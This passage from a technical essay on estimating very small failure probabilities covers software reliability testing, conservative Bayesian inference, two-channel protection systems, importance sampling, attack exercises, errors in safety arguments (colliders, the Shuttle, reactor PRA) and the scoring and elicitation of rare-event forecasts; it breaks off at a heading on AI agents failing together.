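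Testing also has diminishing returns. In data that Littlewood analysed from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds after the 40th failure to 1,054 seconds after the 130th, a less than fourfold increase, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Frequent bugs tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In a large IBM database, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of operation.

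Littlewood's more serious objection is that the last fix may have introduced a new bug, which could make the program worse by any amount. A growth model can't rule this out because it extrapolates from the general trend. Littlewood therefore recommended treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix.

Littlewood and Wright described a stricter rule in 1997. Salako and Muhammad (2025) compare it with newer methods in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Under the 1997 rule, the assessor assumes that the fix changed nothing and keeps the failure in the count. A claim that would have needed 4,602 demands without a failure then needs 9,229 demands in total if one of them fails.

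### Slow systems tested quickly

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives K inputs an hour and each takes R hours to test, the expected testing time before the first failure is

R × K × t / P,

where P is the allowed probability of failure in a mission of t hours. A system that seldom receives an input gets few chances to fail, so testers can run through centuries of its working life quickly. The table uses P = 10^-9, a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test.

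| Inputs the system receives | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

However, testers cannot choose K. A flight-control computer, for example, needs at least about ten inputs a second. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so R rises as K falls and much of the advantage disappears. Someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

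Automation helps with the checking. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test rig that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core and spent most of that time checking answers. Without the checking, the program could handle about a million cases a second. With 32 cores, the rig could test every combination of three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags, about 134 million inputs, in less than a day. If a program passes on every possible input, nobody needs to estimate how often each input occurs. But the result is valid only if the requirements are correct, the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, and the output doesn't depend on hidden information left over from earlier inputs.

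### Testing for independence

If nobody can test a whole system to 10^-9, an obvious alternative is to test its parts to a feasible level and multiply. Butler and Finelli explain why this doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose three separately written programs decide by majority vote. For programs 1 and 2,

P(both fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails) + D,

where D is zero if the failures are independent. The system fails whenever both of these programs fail, so its failure probability is at least P(both fail). To show that the system meets a target of 10^-9, testers would have to show that D is smaller than that, and the only direct way to measure D is to count joint failures. That takes as long as testing the system itself.

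Suppose each program fails on average once in 10^5 hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10^-10 an hour. If the programs actually fail together at a rate of 10^-7 an hour, a century of testing would produce 0.09 joint failures on average, and there is a 92 per cent chance that the testers would see none. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and report a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

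Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their student programs failed often enough to produce many coincidences. A test of very reliable programs that finds no coincidences cannot confirm independence, because it would probably find none even if the failures were not independent. A formula that predicted D from quantities easier to measure would solve the problem, but somebody would first have to check it against many very reliable systems, which would take even more testing.

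### What failure-free operation supports

In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a Bayesian version of the limit. Suppose a system has run for T hours without a failure, and that the assessor began with the uniform prior. The probability that it runs for another t hours without a failure is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. A 99 per cent chance of surviving t hours requires 99t hours of failure-free testing. For a ten-hour mission with a failure probability of 10^-9, the requirement is about 10^10 hours, the same as Butler and Finelli's figure.

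The even chance depends on the prior, and the Jeffreys prior would give 71 per cent. As with attack rates, an optimistic enough prior could support any claim.

Testing works much better for modest claims about systems that seldom have to act. To have 99 per cent confidence that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, an assessor needs about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in 10,000, the number is about 46,000. According to Littlewood, engineers ran the larger test on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that this was good enough.

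An untested figure can also misdirect effort. In Ashmore's example fault tree, an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup's failure rate is 10^-2 and the third part's is 10^-5. If the analyst gives the program a rate of 10^-31, the third part accounts for practically all the risk. If tests support only 10^-2 for the program, the program and backup failing together contributes 10^-4, assuming their failures are independent, and engineers should work on those two first.

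### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs about the software that the evidence justifies, instead of inventing a full prior. Many priors will be consistent with those beliefs. The assessor updates on the test results and reports the least favourable answer that any of these priors gives.

Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the software has a 90 per cent chance of being free of faults. The other 10 per cent could be on any failure probability x. The software passes k tests, and we want to know whether it will handle k more demands. If the whole 10 per cent is on one value of x, the probability that it will is

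(0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^(2k)) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^k).

The worst value of x is the one at which faulty software would have had a 49 per cent chance of passing all the tests, which is about 0.0007 for 1,000 tests. If x were much larger, faulty software would almost certainly have failed a test, and if x were tiny, the future demands would be safe too. At the worst value, the formula gives a 97.4 per cent chance that the future demands are safe, and spreading the 10 per cent over several values of x cannot lower this figure. The uniform prior gives only about 50 per cent.

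Salako and Muhammad solve the general problem, in which the assessor gives the probability that x lies in each of several ranges and the software may already have failed some tests. Stating less about the prior can greatly increase the number of tests needed. With a uniform prior, the software needs 4,602 demands without a failure to support a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46. If the assessor states only how much of that prior lies below 10^-6, between 10^-6 and 10^-4, and above 10^-4, the worst case requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

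A single failure can also invalidate the argument. It would prove that the software in the first example had a fault, and the assessor has said nothing about how unreliable faulty software might be. The worst prior then puts x close to one, and the guaranteed chance of future success falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is reliable even if it is imperfect.

For very small probabilities, the method shortens the testing needed, but not enough to make it practical. With the same 90 per cent belief, showing a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission takes about 4 × 10^8 hours of testing. That is one twenty-fifth of the time needed under the uniform prior, but still about 45,000 years. To make the claim after 10,000 hours, the assessor would have to be about 99.9997 per cent sure beforehand that the software had no faults. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge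 that such claims need prior beliefs that strongly influence the result, and that it would be useful to know when those beliefs can be justified.

The calculations also assume that test results are independent. If a team runs each of 4,600 tests ten times under nearly identical conditions, it has 46,000 results but perhaps only 4,600 tests' worth of evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method to this problem. Salako and Muhammad, drawing on related work, report that even small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

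### A second channel that may be perfect

In some protection systems, either of two channels can shut the plant down. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities gives the wrong probability that both fail if the same demands are hard for both. Littlewood proposed multiplying a different pair of quantities when one channel is simple enough that it may have no design faults.

At Sizewell B, the primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary was hard-wired and much simpler. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail through a design fault in the channels. If B is imperfect, we can assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Then

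P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 10^-4 and p_B is 10^-2, the bound is 10^-6. Testing can support the figure for p_A, and a combination of mathematical proof, analysis and testing might support the figure for p_B. Showing 10^-6 by testing alone, with 99 per cent confidence, would take about 4.6 million demands.

The multiplication still requires independence, but of a more plausible kind. A hard demand can make both A and B more likely to fail, so their failures may not be independent. But it can't make B less likely to be perfect, because whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) proved the bound for known p_A and p_B in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

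In practice, assessors are unsure of both numbers, and their doubts may be linked. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the engineers understood the plant well, so that p_A is 10^-4 and p_B is 0.01. If they misunderstood it, p_A is 10^-3 and p_B is 0.1. The averages are 1.9 × 10^-4 and 0.019, and their product is 3.6 × 10^-6. The correct bound is

0.9 × 10^-4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 10^-3 × 0.1 = 1.1 × 10^-5,

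which is three times higher, because one misunderstanding would make both channels worse.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, derived results for assessors who can describe their doubts about each number but not how those doubts are related. Not knowing how they are related makes the bound more pessimistic. In this example the bound need not exceed 1.1 × 10^-5, because the two bad cases already coincide completely.

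Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the argument to computers that run continuously and must meet deadlines. Engineers measure how often channel A misses a deadline and use mathematical analysis to argue that channel B never will. Burns and Littlewood argue that even the assessor's doubts about the two channels are independent, because they concern different kinds of evidence. This is plausible for mistakes in measurement or analysis, but not for a deadline that is wrong in both channels' requirements. They exclude that kind of error from the calculation.

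Confidence that B is perfect is hard to gain by testing, because a program with a minute failure probability would pass the same tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, note that in the worst case, even infinitely many successful tests would not increase it. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability no higher than some small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

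P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

With ε at 10^-7 and the earlier figures for p_A and p_B, the bound for the whole system is about 1.1 × 10^-6, hardly worse than before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an ε of about 10^-4 would be small enough for a reactor channel that faces two demands a year for 50 years, since the channel would have a 99 per cent chance of never failing. But that ε would raise the bound for the whole system to about 10^-4. A developer who wants to claim 10^-6 for the system needs an ε well below 10^-6.

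The bound also covers only the two channels, not the equipment that feeds them. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data. That software had no separately designed backup.

### Importance sampling

Analysts can use importance sampling to estimate a very small failure probability in a computer simulation. They draw the conditions x from an artificial distribution g that makes failures more common than they are under the real distribution f. To correct for this, they give each simulated failure the weight f(x)/g(x). The average weight per run, counting runs without a failure as zero, estimates the real failure probability.

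Take the imaginary plant with four safeguards that each fail once in a hundred demands. If they are independent, the probability that all four fail is 10^-8, so an ordinary simulation needs 100 million runs to produce one such failure on average. Suppose the analyst makes each safeguard fail half the time instead. All four then fail in one run in sixteen, and each of these runs gets the weight

(0.01 / 0.5)^4 = 1.6 × 10^-7.

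In 10,000 runs there will be about 625 such failures. The estimate is then 625 × 1.6 × 10^-7 / 10,000 = 10^-8, with a standard error of about 4 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need nearly 70 billion runs to be as precise.

The analyst had to know f to calculate the weights, and here f includes the assumption of independence. In the plant where the other three safeguards each fail half the time once the first has failed, the probability of losing all four is 1.25 × 10^-3, so the correct weight is 0.02. The same 625 simulated failures give an estimate of 10^-8 or 1.25 × 10^-3, depending on which plant the analyst assumes. Importance sampling makes the calculation faster but provides no evidence that its assumptions are true.

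The artificial distribution also has to produce every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose the four safeguards share an electrical panel that fails with probability 0.001, and the analyst makes the safeguards fail more often but leaves the panel at its real rate. The panel has a 37 per cent chance of never failing in 1,000 runs. If it never fails, the analyst would report an estimate near 10^-8, with a standard error of about 12 per cent, when the true probability is about 10^-3.

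Analysts usually don't have f for sabotage. They may know how often the wind blows from the north, but not how often an insider will disable the panel. A command sequence that occurs by chance once in 10^12 inputs would get a tiny weight, even though an attacker who knew it would use it every time.

### When an attacker picks the inputs

Test results apply to future use only if the inputs arrive with the same frequencies as in the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the match must be exact, because a single extra input can make the results worthless. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. A customer could have 10^8 hours of failure-free records, enough to bound the failure rate at 3 × 10^-8 an hour, in which that combination never occurs.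 If a new application happens to produce it, the software could then fail regularly.

In a footnote, Ladkin and Littlewood add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually. The records would still be accurate about accidental failures, but once the insider acted, the probability of failure would be close to one.

Further random testing would hardly help. If the combination turns up once in 10^12 inputs, a billion random tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Somebody who reads the manual or the code might find it in an afternoon. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Ordinary operation would have revealed the dependence only if the signal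 had happened to fail.

Exhaustive tests remain valid when an attacker picks the inputs, because every input has been tested. The argument from a possibly perfect channel also holds in part. If an attacker finds an input that defeats channel A, p_A becomes one, and the bound on the system's failure probability rises from 10^-6 to p_B, or 10^-2. The weaker bound is still useful, because no input can make channel B fail if it is perfect. Neither argument covers an attacker who cuts a channel's cables or replaces its software.

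### Attack exercises

An organisation can test how often attackers would succeed by hiring people to attack it. Companies and governments run such exercises against buildings, computer networks and AI models. Each exercise provides evidence about the conditional success probability, which is the chance that all the safeguards fail given an attempt.

Suppose the defenders win 60 exercises out of 60. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on an attack's chance of success is about 5 per cent. Because each exercise pits attackers against the whole system, this bound allows for any dependence among the safeguards that these attackers could exploit. If the organisation had tested four safeguards separately, 60 times each with no failures, it could bound each safeguard's chance of failure at about 5 per cent. Multiplying these bounds would give about 6 × 10^-6, but this is justified only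 if an attacker who can defeat one safeguard is no more likely to defeat the others.

The 60 exercises also have to be independent. If six teams each made ten similar attempts, each team's last nine attempts may add little information to its first. In the worst case there are effectively only six trials, which is too few for the rule of three, and the exact upper bound is 39 per cent.

The bound applies to attackers like those in the exercises. Hired attackers usually have a deadline and rules that forbid bribery, kidnapping and serious damage. Suppose one real attacker in five has better resources than any of the teams and succeeds half the time. Even if all the other attackers always fail, the overall chance of success is 10 per cent, twice the bound.

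Exercises also give no information about the attempt rate, because the organisers decide when the attacks happen.

An exercise that the attackers win is often more useful than one they lose, since it reveals a route that works. Closing that route changes the system, however, so the earlier exercises tested a different one. The repair may also have opened another route, just as a bug fix can introduce a new bug, and repeating the same attack mainly checks the repair.

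To support a claim that attacks succeed only one time in 1,000, the defences would have to go undefeated in about 3,000 exercises. At one exercise a week, that would take 58 years, and both the defences and the attackers would change many times in that time.

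## The chance that the estimate's own argument is wrong

Nobody can run enough tests to confirm a probability of one in a billion, so anyone who reports such a figure has derived it from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the figure is then conditional. It is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and readers need the probability of the disaster whether or not it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,

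P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An argument error is a mistake in the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at 10^-9, the chance of an argument error is one in a thousand, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if there is an error. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10^-9 to the total probability, and the case where it contains an error contributes 10^-6, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. Even a report that calls the disaster impossible has shown only that its probability is zero if the argument is sound.

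If the argument for an estimate of 10^-9 contains an unknown error, the true probability can be lower by at most 10^-9, but it can be higher by far more. For an estimate of 50 per cent, an unknown error could just as well make the true probability lower as higher. The correction for such errors also hardly matters for larger estimates, since adding one in a million to a 10 per cent risk barely changes it.

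Ord and colleagues apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the reported 10^-9 should stand, the weighted average is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the times they give a drug, although lives depend on it. Scientists probably make fewer mistakes, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their error rate is many orders of magnitude lower, and suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In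 a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription.

A correct calculation can still start from a bad model. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15, because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The theory itself can fail too. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three factors:

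P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

The last factor assumes that calculation errors are independent of errors in the model and theory. This may be false, since a hurried team could be careless about all three. But because one error is enough to spoil the argument, such dependence lowers the risk. If the theory, model and calculation each fail 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 3 per cent if they are independent and 1 per cent if they always fail together.

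### The particle colliders

Physicists have had to consider whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York could destroy the Earth, for example by creating a clump of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter. The collider's safety report relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this, a 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation.

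Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to bound. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. The safety case had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

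The episode shows that experts can overlook a gap in an important safety argument. But Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk below 10^-12 a year, lower than the earlier estimate, so in this case the gap had not led experts to underestimate the danger.

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments in sequence:

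1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once.
2. If they were stable, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, and physicists think that stable ones could not.
3. If they could do that too, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

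All three arguments would have to fail before the collider posed a danger, which makes this safety case much stronger than a single chain of 30 steps. The three could still share a mistake, since the same two physicists assembled them. Their paper gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. A probability that small can only be conditional on the physics being right.

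Ord and colleagues asked how low the risk from the collider would have to be to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a limit of, say, 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, has to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If only one such argument in 10,000 contained a serious error, the probability of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought that nobody had justified so low a figure, and that the safety report should not settle the question.

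### If the argument is wrong

The total probability of X depends almost entirely on P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what that value is. The table shows how the total changes with P(X | not A) when the calculated probability is 10^-9 and the chance of an error in the argument is one in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Overall probability |
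|---|---|
| 10^-1 | 10^-4 |
| 10^-3 | 10^-6 |
| 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-9 |

*Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises arguments that give a non-negligible probability to an implausible claim without offering new evidence for it. The criticism applies to the figure of one in a thousand in the second row, because nobody derived it from anything. Ord and colleagues could correctly reply that a figure of one in a million would also need an argument, but this leaves the total undetermined rather than high.

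P(not A) and P(X | not A) also have to refer to the same kind of error. If "wrong" includes every misprint, P(not A) may be 10 per cent or more, but P(X | not A) is tiny because a misprint hardly ever conceals a catastrophe. P(X | not A) is larger if "wrong" includes only errors that could conceal one, but retraction rates are then weak evidence about P(not A). Multiplying the error rate for misprints by the probability of catastrophe given a failed theory produces a number that is much too high.

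Suppose that of 1,000 flawed arguments, 900 have slips that leave the true probability near 10^-8, 99 have worse mistakes that leave it near 10^-6, and one omits a route to disaster that has a probability of 0.1. The average probability is then about 10^-4, and almost all of it comes from that last argument. An assessor therefore needs to estimate how often arguments of this kind omit a likely route, which is a much narrower question than how often scientists make mistakes.

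Engineers can sometimes estimate how likely a failure would be if the original argument were wrong. The imaginary plant's figure of 10^-8 for losing all four safeguards assumes independence, and it rises to about 5 × 10^-4 if the safeguards share 5 per cent of their failures. An assessor who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is wrong should therefore report about 5 × 10^-5. The assessor can support the 5 × 10^-4 figure with records of shared failures, but no comparable record exists for a collider.

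Some critics worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection called Pascal's mugging, in which somebody claims a harm so enormous that it outweighs everything else even at a minute probability. The paper answers that the probabilities under discussion for AI are not minute. Neither problem arises for sabotage of a plant, where the mechanism is obvious and the harm is finite.

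### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 flights to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose only one.

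The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights, having lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39 per cent if the risk had been one in 100 per flight.

Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant rate from about one in 560 to one in 19, so they don't prove that the engineers' figure was exact. The engineers had little data and, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes, no large statistical trials to draw on, so their better estimate was still a matter of judgement.

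A reader of the managers' figure could have used the formula to get much closer to the true risk. If the reader had allowed a 10 per cent chance that the figure had no sound basis, and in that case expected one loss in 50 flights, as for an ordinary rocket, the overall estimate would have been one in 500. This correction is easier to defend than the one for colliders, because P(X | not A) comes from the base rate for rockets.

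### The Reactor Safety Study under review

Rasmussen's team had a much better method than NASA's managers, and its estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years has held up better. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. After a year, the group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

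The reviewers found that the team had made the estimate too high by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the crew at Browns Ferry did, and may have made it too low by treating common causes poorly. They blamed the narrow bounds on thin data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and faulty statistics, including some incorrect methods the team had invented. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team claimed.

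Bounds that are too narrow can make the expected frequency too low even if the central estimate is right, because the possible high values raise the mean more than the possible low ones reduce it. Suppose the true melt frequency has a log-normal distribution with a median of 5 × 10^-5. If the 90 per cent range extends a factor of three each way, the mean is 6 × 10^-5. If it extends a factor of ten, the mean is 1.3 × 10^-4, and at a factor of 30 it is 4 × 10^-4.

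Six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1983, American plants had run for about 575 reactor-years, and at Rasmussen's rate the chance of a melt in that time was only 3 per cent. But no other American power reactor has melted since, and about 100 reactors running for four more decades have brought the total to nearly 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of exactly one melt in that time is about 20 per cent at both Rasmussen's rate and ten times his rate, so we cannot tell from fifty years of American experience which of the two is closer to the true rate.

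### Rankings and totals

Defenders of PRA reply that its ranking of weaknesses is more useful than the total. In its 1984 reference document, the NRC advised readers to put more weight on the relative importance of weaknesses than on the exact numbers. Two analysts given the same data and assumptions might still produce core-melt frequencies that differ by a factor of three. A mistake that doubles every failure rate in a fault tree would raise the total but usually leave the order of the weaknesses much the same.

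Three Mile Island supports this defence. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors mattered more. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The accident began when a relief valve stuck open, which had the effect of a small leak, and the operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling.

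The defence is weaker for comparisons between plants, where different teams make different assumptions. In *Failing the Grade*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2000) compared the studies of the twin plants Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. Some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek, according to the owners' figures. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee first appeared 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, a plant of the same design with the same owner, but the ratio fell to two after recalculation. Lochbaum attributed these differences to the lack of minimum standards for such studies.

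*IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues, 1989), a report for Greenpeace, found that analysts' results differed most where failures depend on one another. Different teams studying the same system could get results several orders of magnitude apart. The report also noted a bias in the published totals. Analysts find weaknesses as they work, the owner repairs them, and the published figure describes the repaired plant. Anyone who applies that figure to plants that nobody has analysed yet will underestimate their risk.

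Both reports come from opponents of the industry, but the NRC itself found that published core-melt estimates for American plants differed by a factor of about a hundred, and that it was extremely hard to say why. However, its early study of accident precursors agreed with the calculated frequencies to within about a factor of ten, which is respectable for an estimate of 10^-4 but is no evidence that estimates of 10^-9 are accurate.

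A ranking of accidental causes is a poor guide to sabotage, because a part that seldom fails by accident may be a saboteur's first choice.

### Scoring very small forecasts

Forecasters' track records can hardly test forecasts of very small probabilities, so they are a poor fallback when arguments are unreliable. If an event has a true probability of 10^-3 in each case, the rule of three implies that it takes about 3,000 independent and comparable cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

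A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), for example, applies to an AI forecasting system. For N events with forecasts f and outcomes o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)^2,

and lower is better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10^-3 costs 10^-6 and a forecast of 10^-6 costs 10^-12. Both look perfect. On a single everyday question, a forecaster who gives 60 per cent to something that happens pays 0.16, as much as 160,000 of those correct forecasts of 10^-3.

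The penalty under the logarithmic score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the rare event occurs, the penalty is 6.9 for the forecast of 10^-3 and 13.8 for the forecast of 10^-6. Under the Brier score, both penalties are almost exactly 1.

Suppose two forecasters each judge 3,000 cases, each with a true probability of 10^-3. The first always says 10^-3 and the second always says 10^-6.

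| Events in 3,000 cases | Chance of this | Better Brier score | Better logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Second | Second |
| One | 15% | Second | First |
| Two or more | 80% | First | First |

The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of a thousand but has a 20 per cent chance of getting the better Brier score, compared with 5 per cent for the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare events. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event impossible if it then happens. But neither score helps when there are few cases. After 100 cases without an event, the forecasters' total logarithmic scores differ by only 0.1, which is almost no evidence for either forecaster. Even 3,000 cases are far too few to distinguish 10^-6 from 10^-9.

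### Asking people for very small probabilities

Analysts often have to ask experts for the attempt rate, and the wording of the question can greatly change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public on the chance of human extinction by 2100. Some respondents answered in the form "1 in ..." after seeing examples such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a one-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes an American president. Their median answer was one in 15 million, far lower than the figures from people who answered in percentages.

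The median is just below the probability of the rarest example, so respondents may have had no view on extinction and simply placed it on the scale they were shown. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought the effect probably mattered less for experts, who mostly had settled views, and for superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. This is plausible, but the survey of the public did not test it.

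The institute wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people tend to treat a very small probability as zero until somebody asks them to think about it, and then overestimate it. An interviewer who asks a security expert to imagine an attack in detail may therefore raise the expert's estimate without adding any information. The institute planned to develop and test better methods.

Discussion does not reliably help either. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

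The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the latest results. The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. This cannot settle which group is right about extinction, because even 38 questions about events with a probability of 10^-3 would produce only 0.04 events on average.

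*False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) is similarly cautious, noting that superforecasting aims at many correct predictions with few false alarms, and that nobody knows how much its methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. It also argues that critics who would rather prepare for such events than forecast them still need some idea of how likely the events are to decide how much to spend.

An analyst estimating an attempt rate can at least put the same question to two groups of experts, asking one for a percentage and the other for odds. If the first group says 1 per cent a year and the second says one in a million, their average is not worth reporting.

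### Practical checks

The most direct protection against an error in the argument is to have someone else redo the work. Ord and colleagues recommend independent recalculation and, where possible, a second argument from a different theory or model. They think these measures could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Whether they do depends on what the reviewers have in common. Suppose that one estimate in 100 contains a serious error, and that anyone with the usual training would find the same nine in ten of these errors. One reviewer reduces the chance of an error to one in 1,000. A second reviewer with the same training doesn't reduce it further, because the remaining errors are the ones such reviewers always miss. A specialist in another field or a former burglar might find some of them.

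Reviewers have to be able to follow the calculation behind an estimate. Lewis and colleagues called the Reactor Safety Study "inscrutable" because its calculations were so hard to trace, and they thought this had weakened its peer review.

Recalculating the estimate will not reveal a route to failure that the tree omits. Ord and colleagues suggest appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real and a "blue team" to try to assess it objectively, with several rounds of mutual criticism. If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 routes and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all routes, there are 25 in total, and since the teams found 23 between them, two are still missing.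 This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so if both teams overlook the same obscure routes, the true number missing is higher.

A plant can also test an estimate against more common events. A model that puts the probability of losing all four safeguards at 10^-8 should also predict how often two fail together, and the plant can compare that prediction with its records. If double failures are a hundred times more common than predicted, the figure for all four is almost certainly wrong. If the rates match, the figure is more credible for accidents, but the records can't test it for sabotage that no one has yet attempted.

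Finally, analysts can report each factor separately, so that readers can see which claim to check and replace one factor when new evidence arrives. A term for deliberate failure of 3 × 10^-5 a year could mean one attempt in 10,000 years with a 30 per cent chance of success, or one attempt in 333 years with a 1 per cent chance. In the first case the figure depends mainly on a belief that hardly anyone will try, which no exercise can test. In the second it depends on defences that stop 99 attacks in 100, and a few hundred exercises could show whether they do, at least against attackers like those in the exercises.

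## AI agents that fail together

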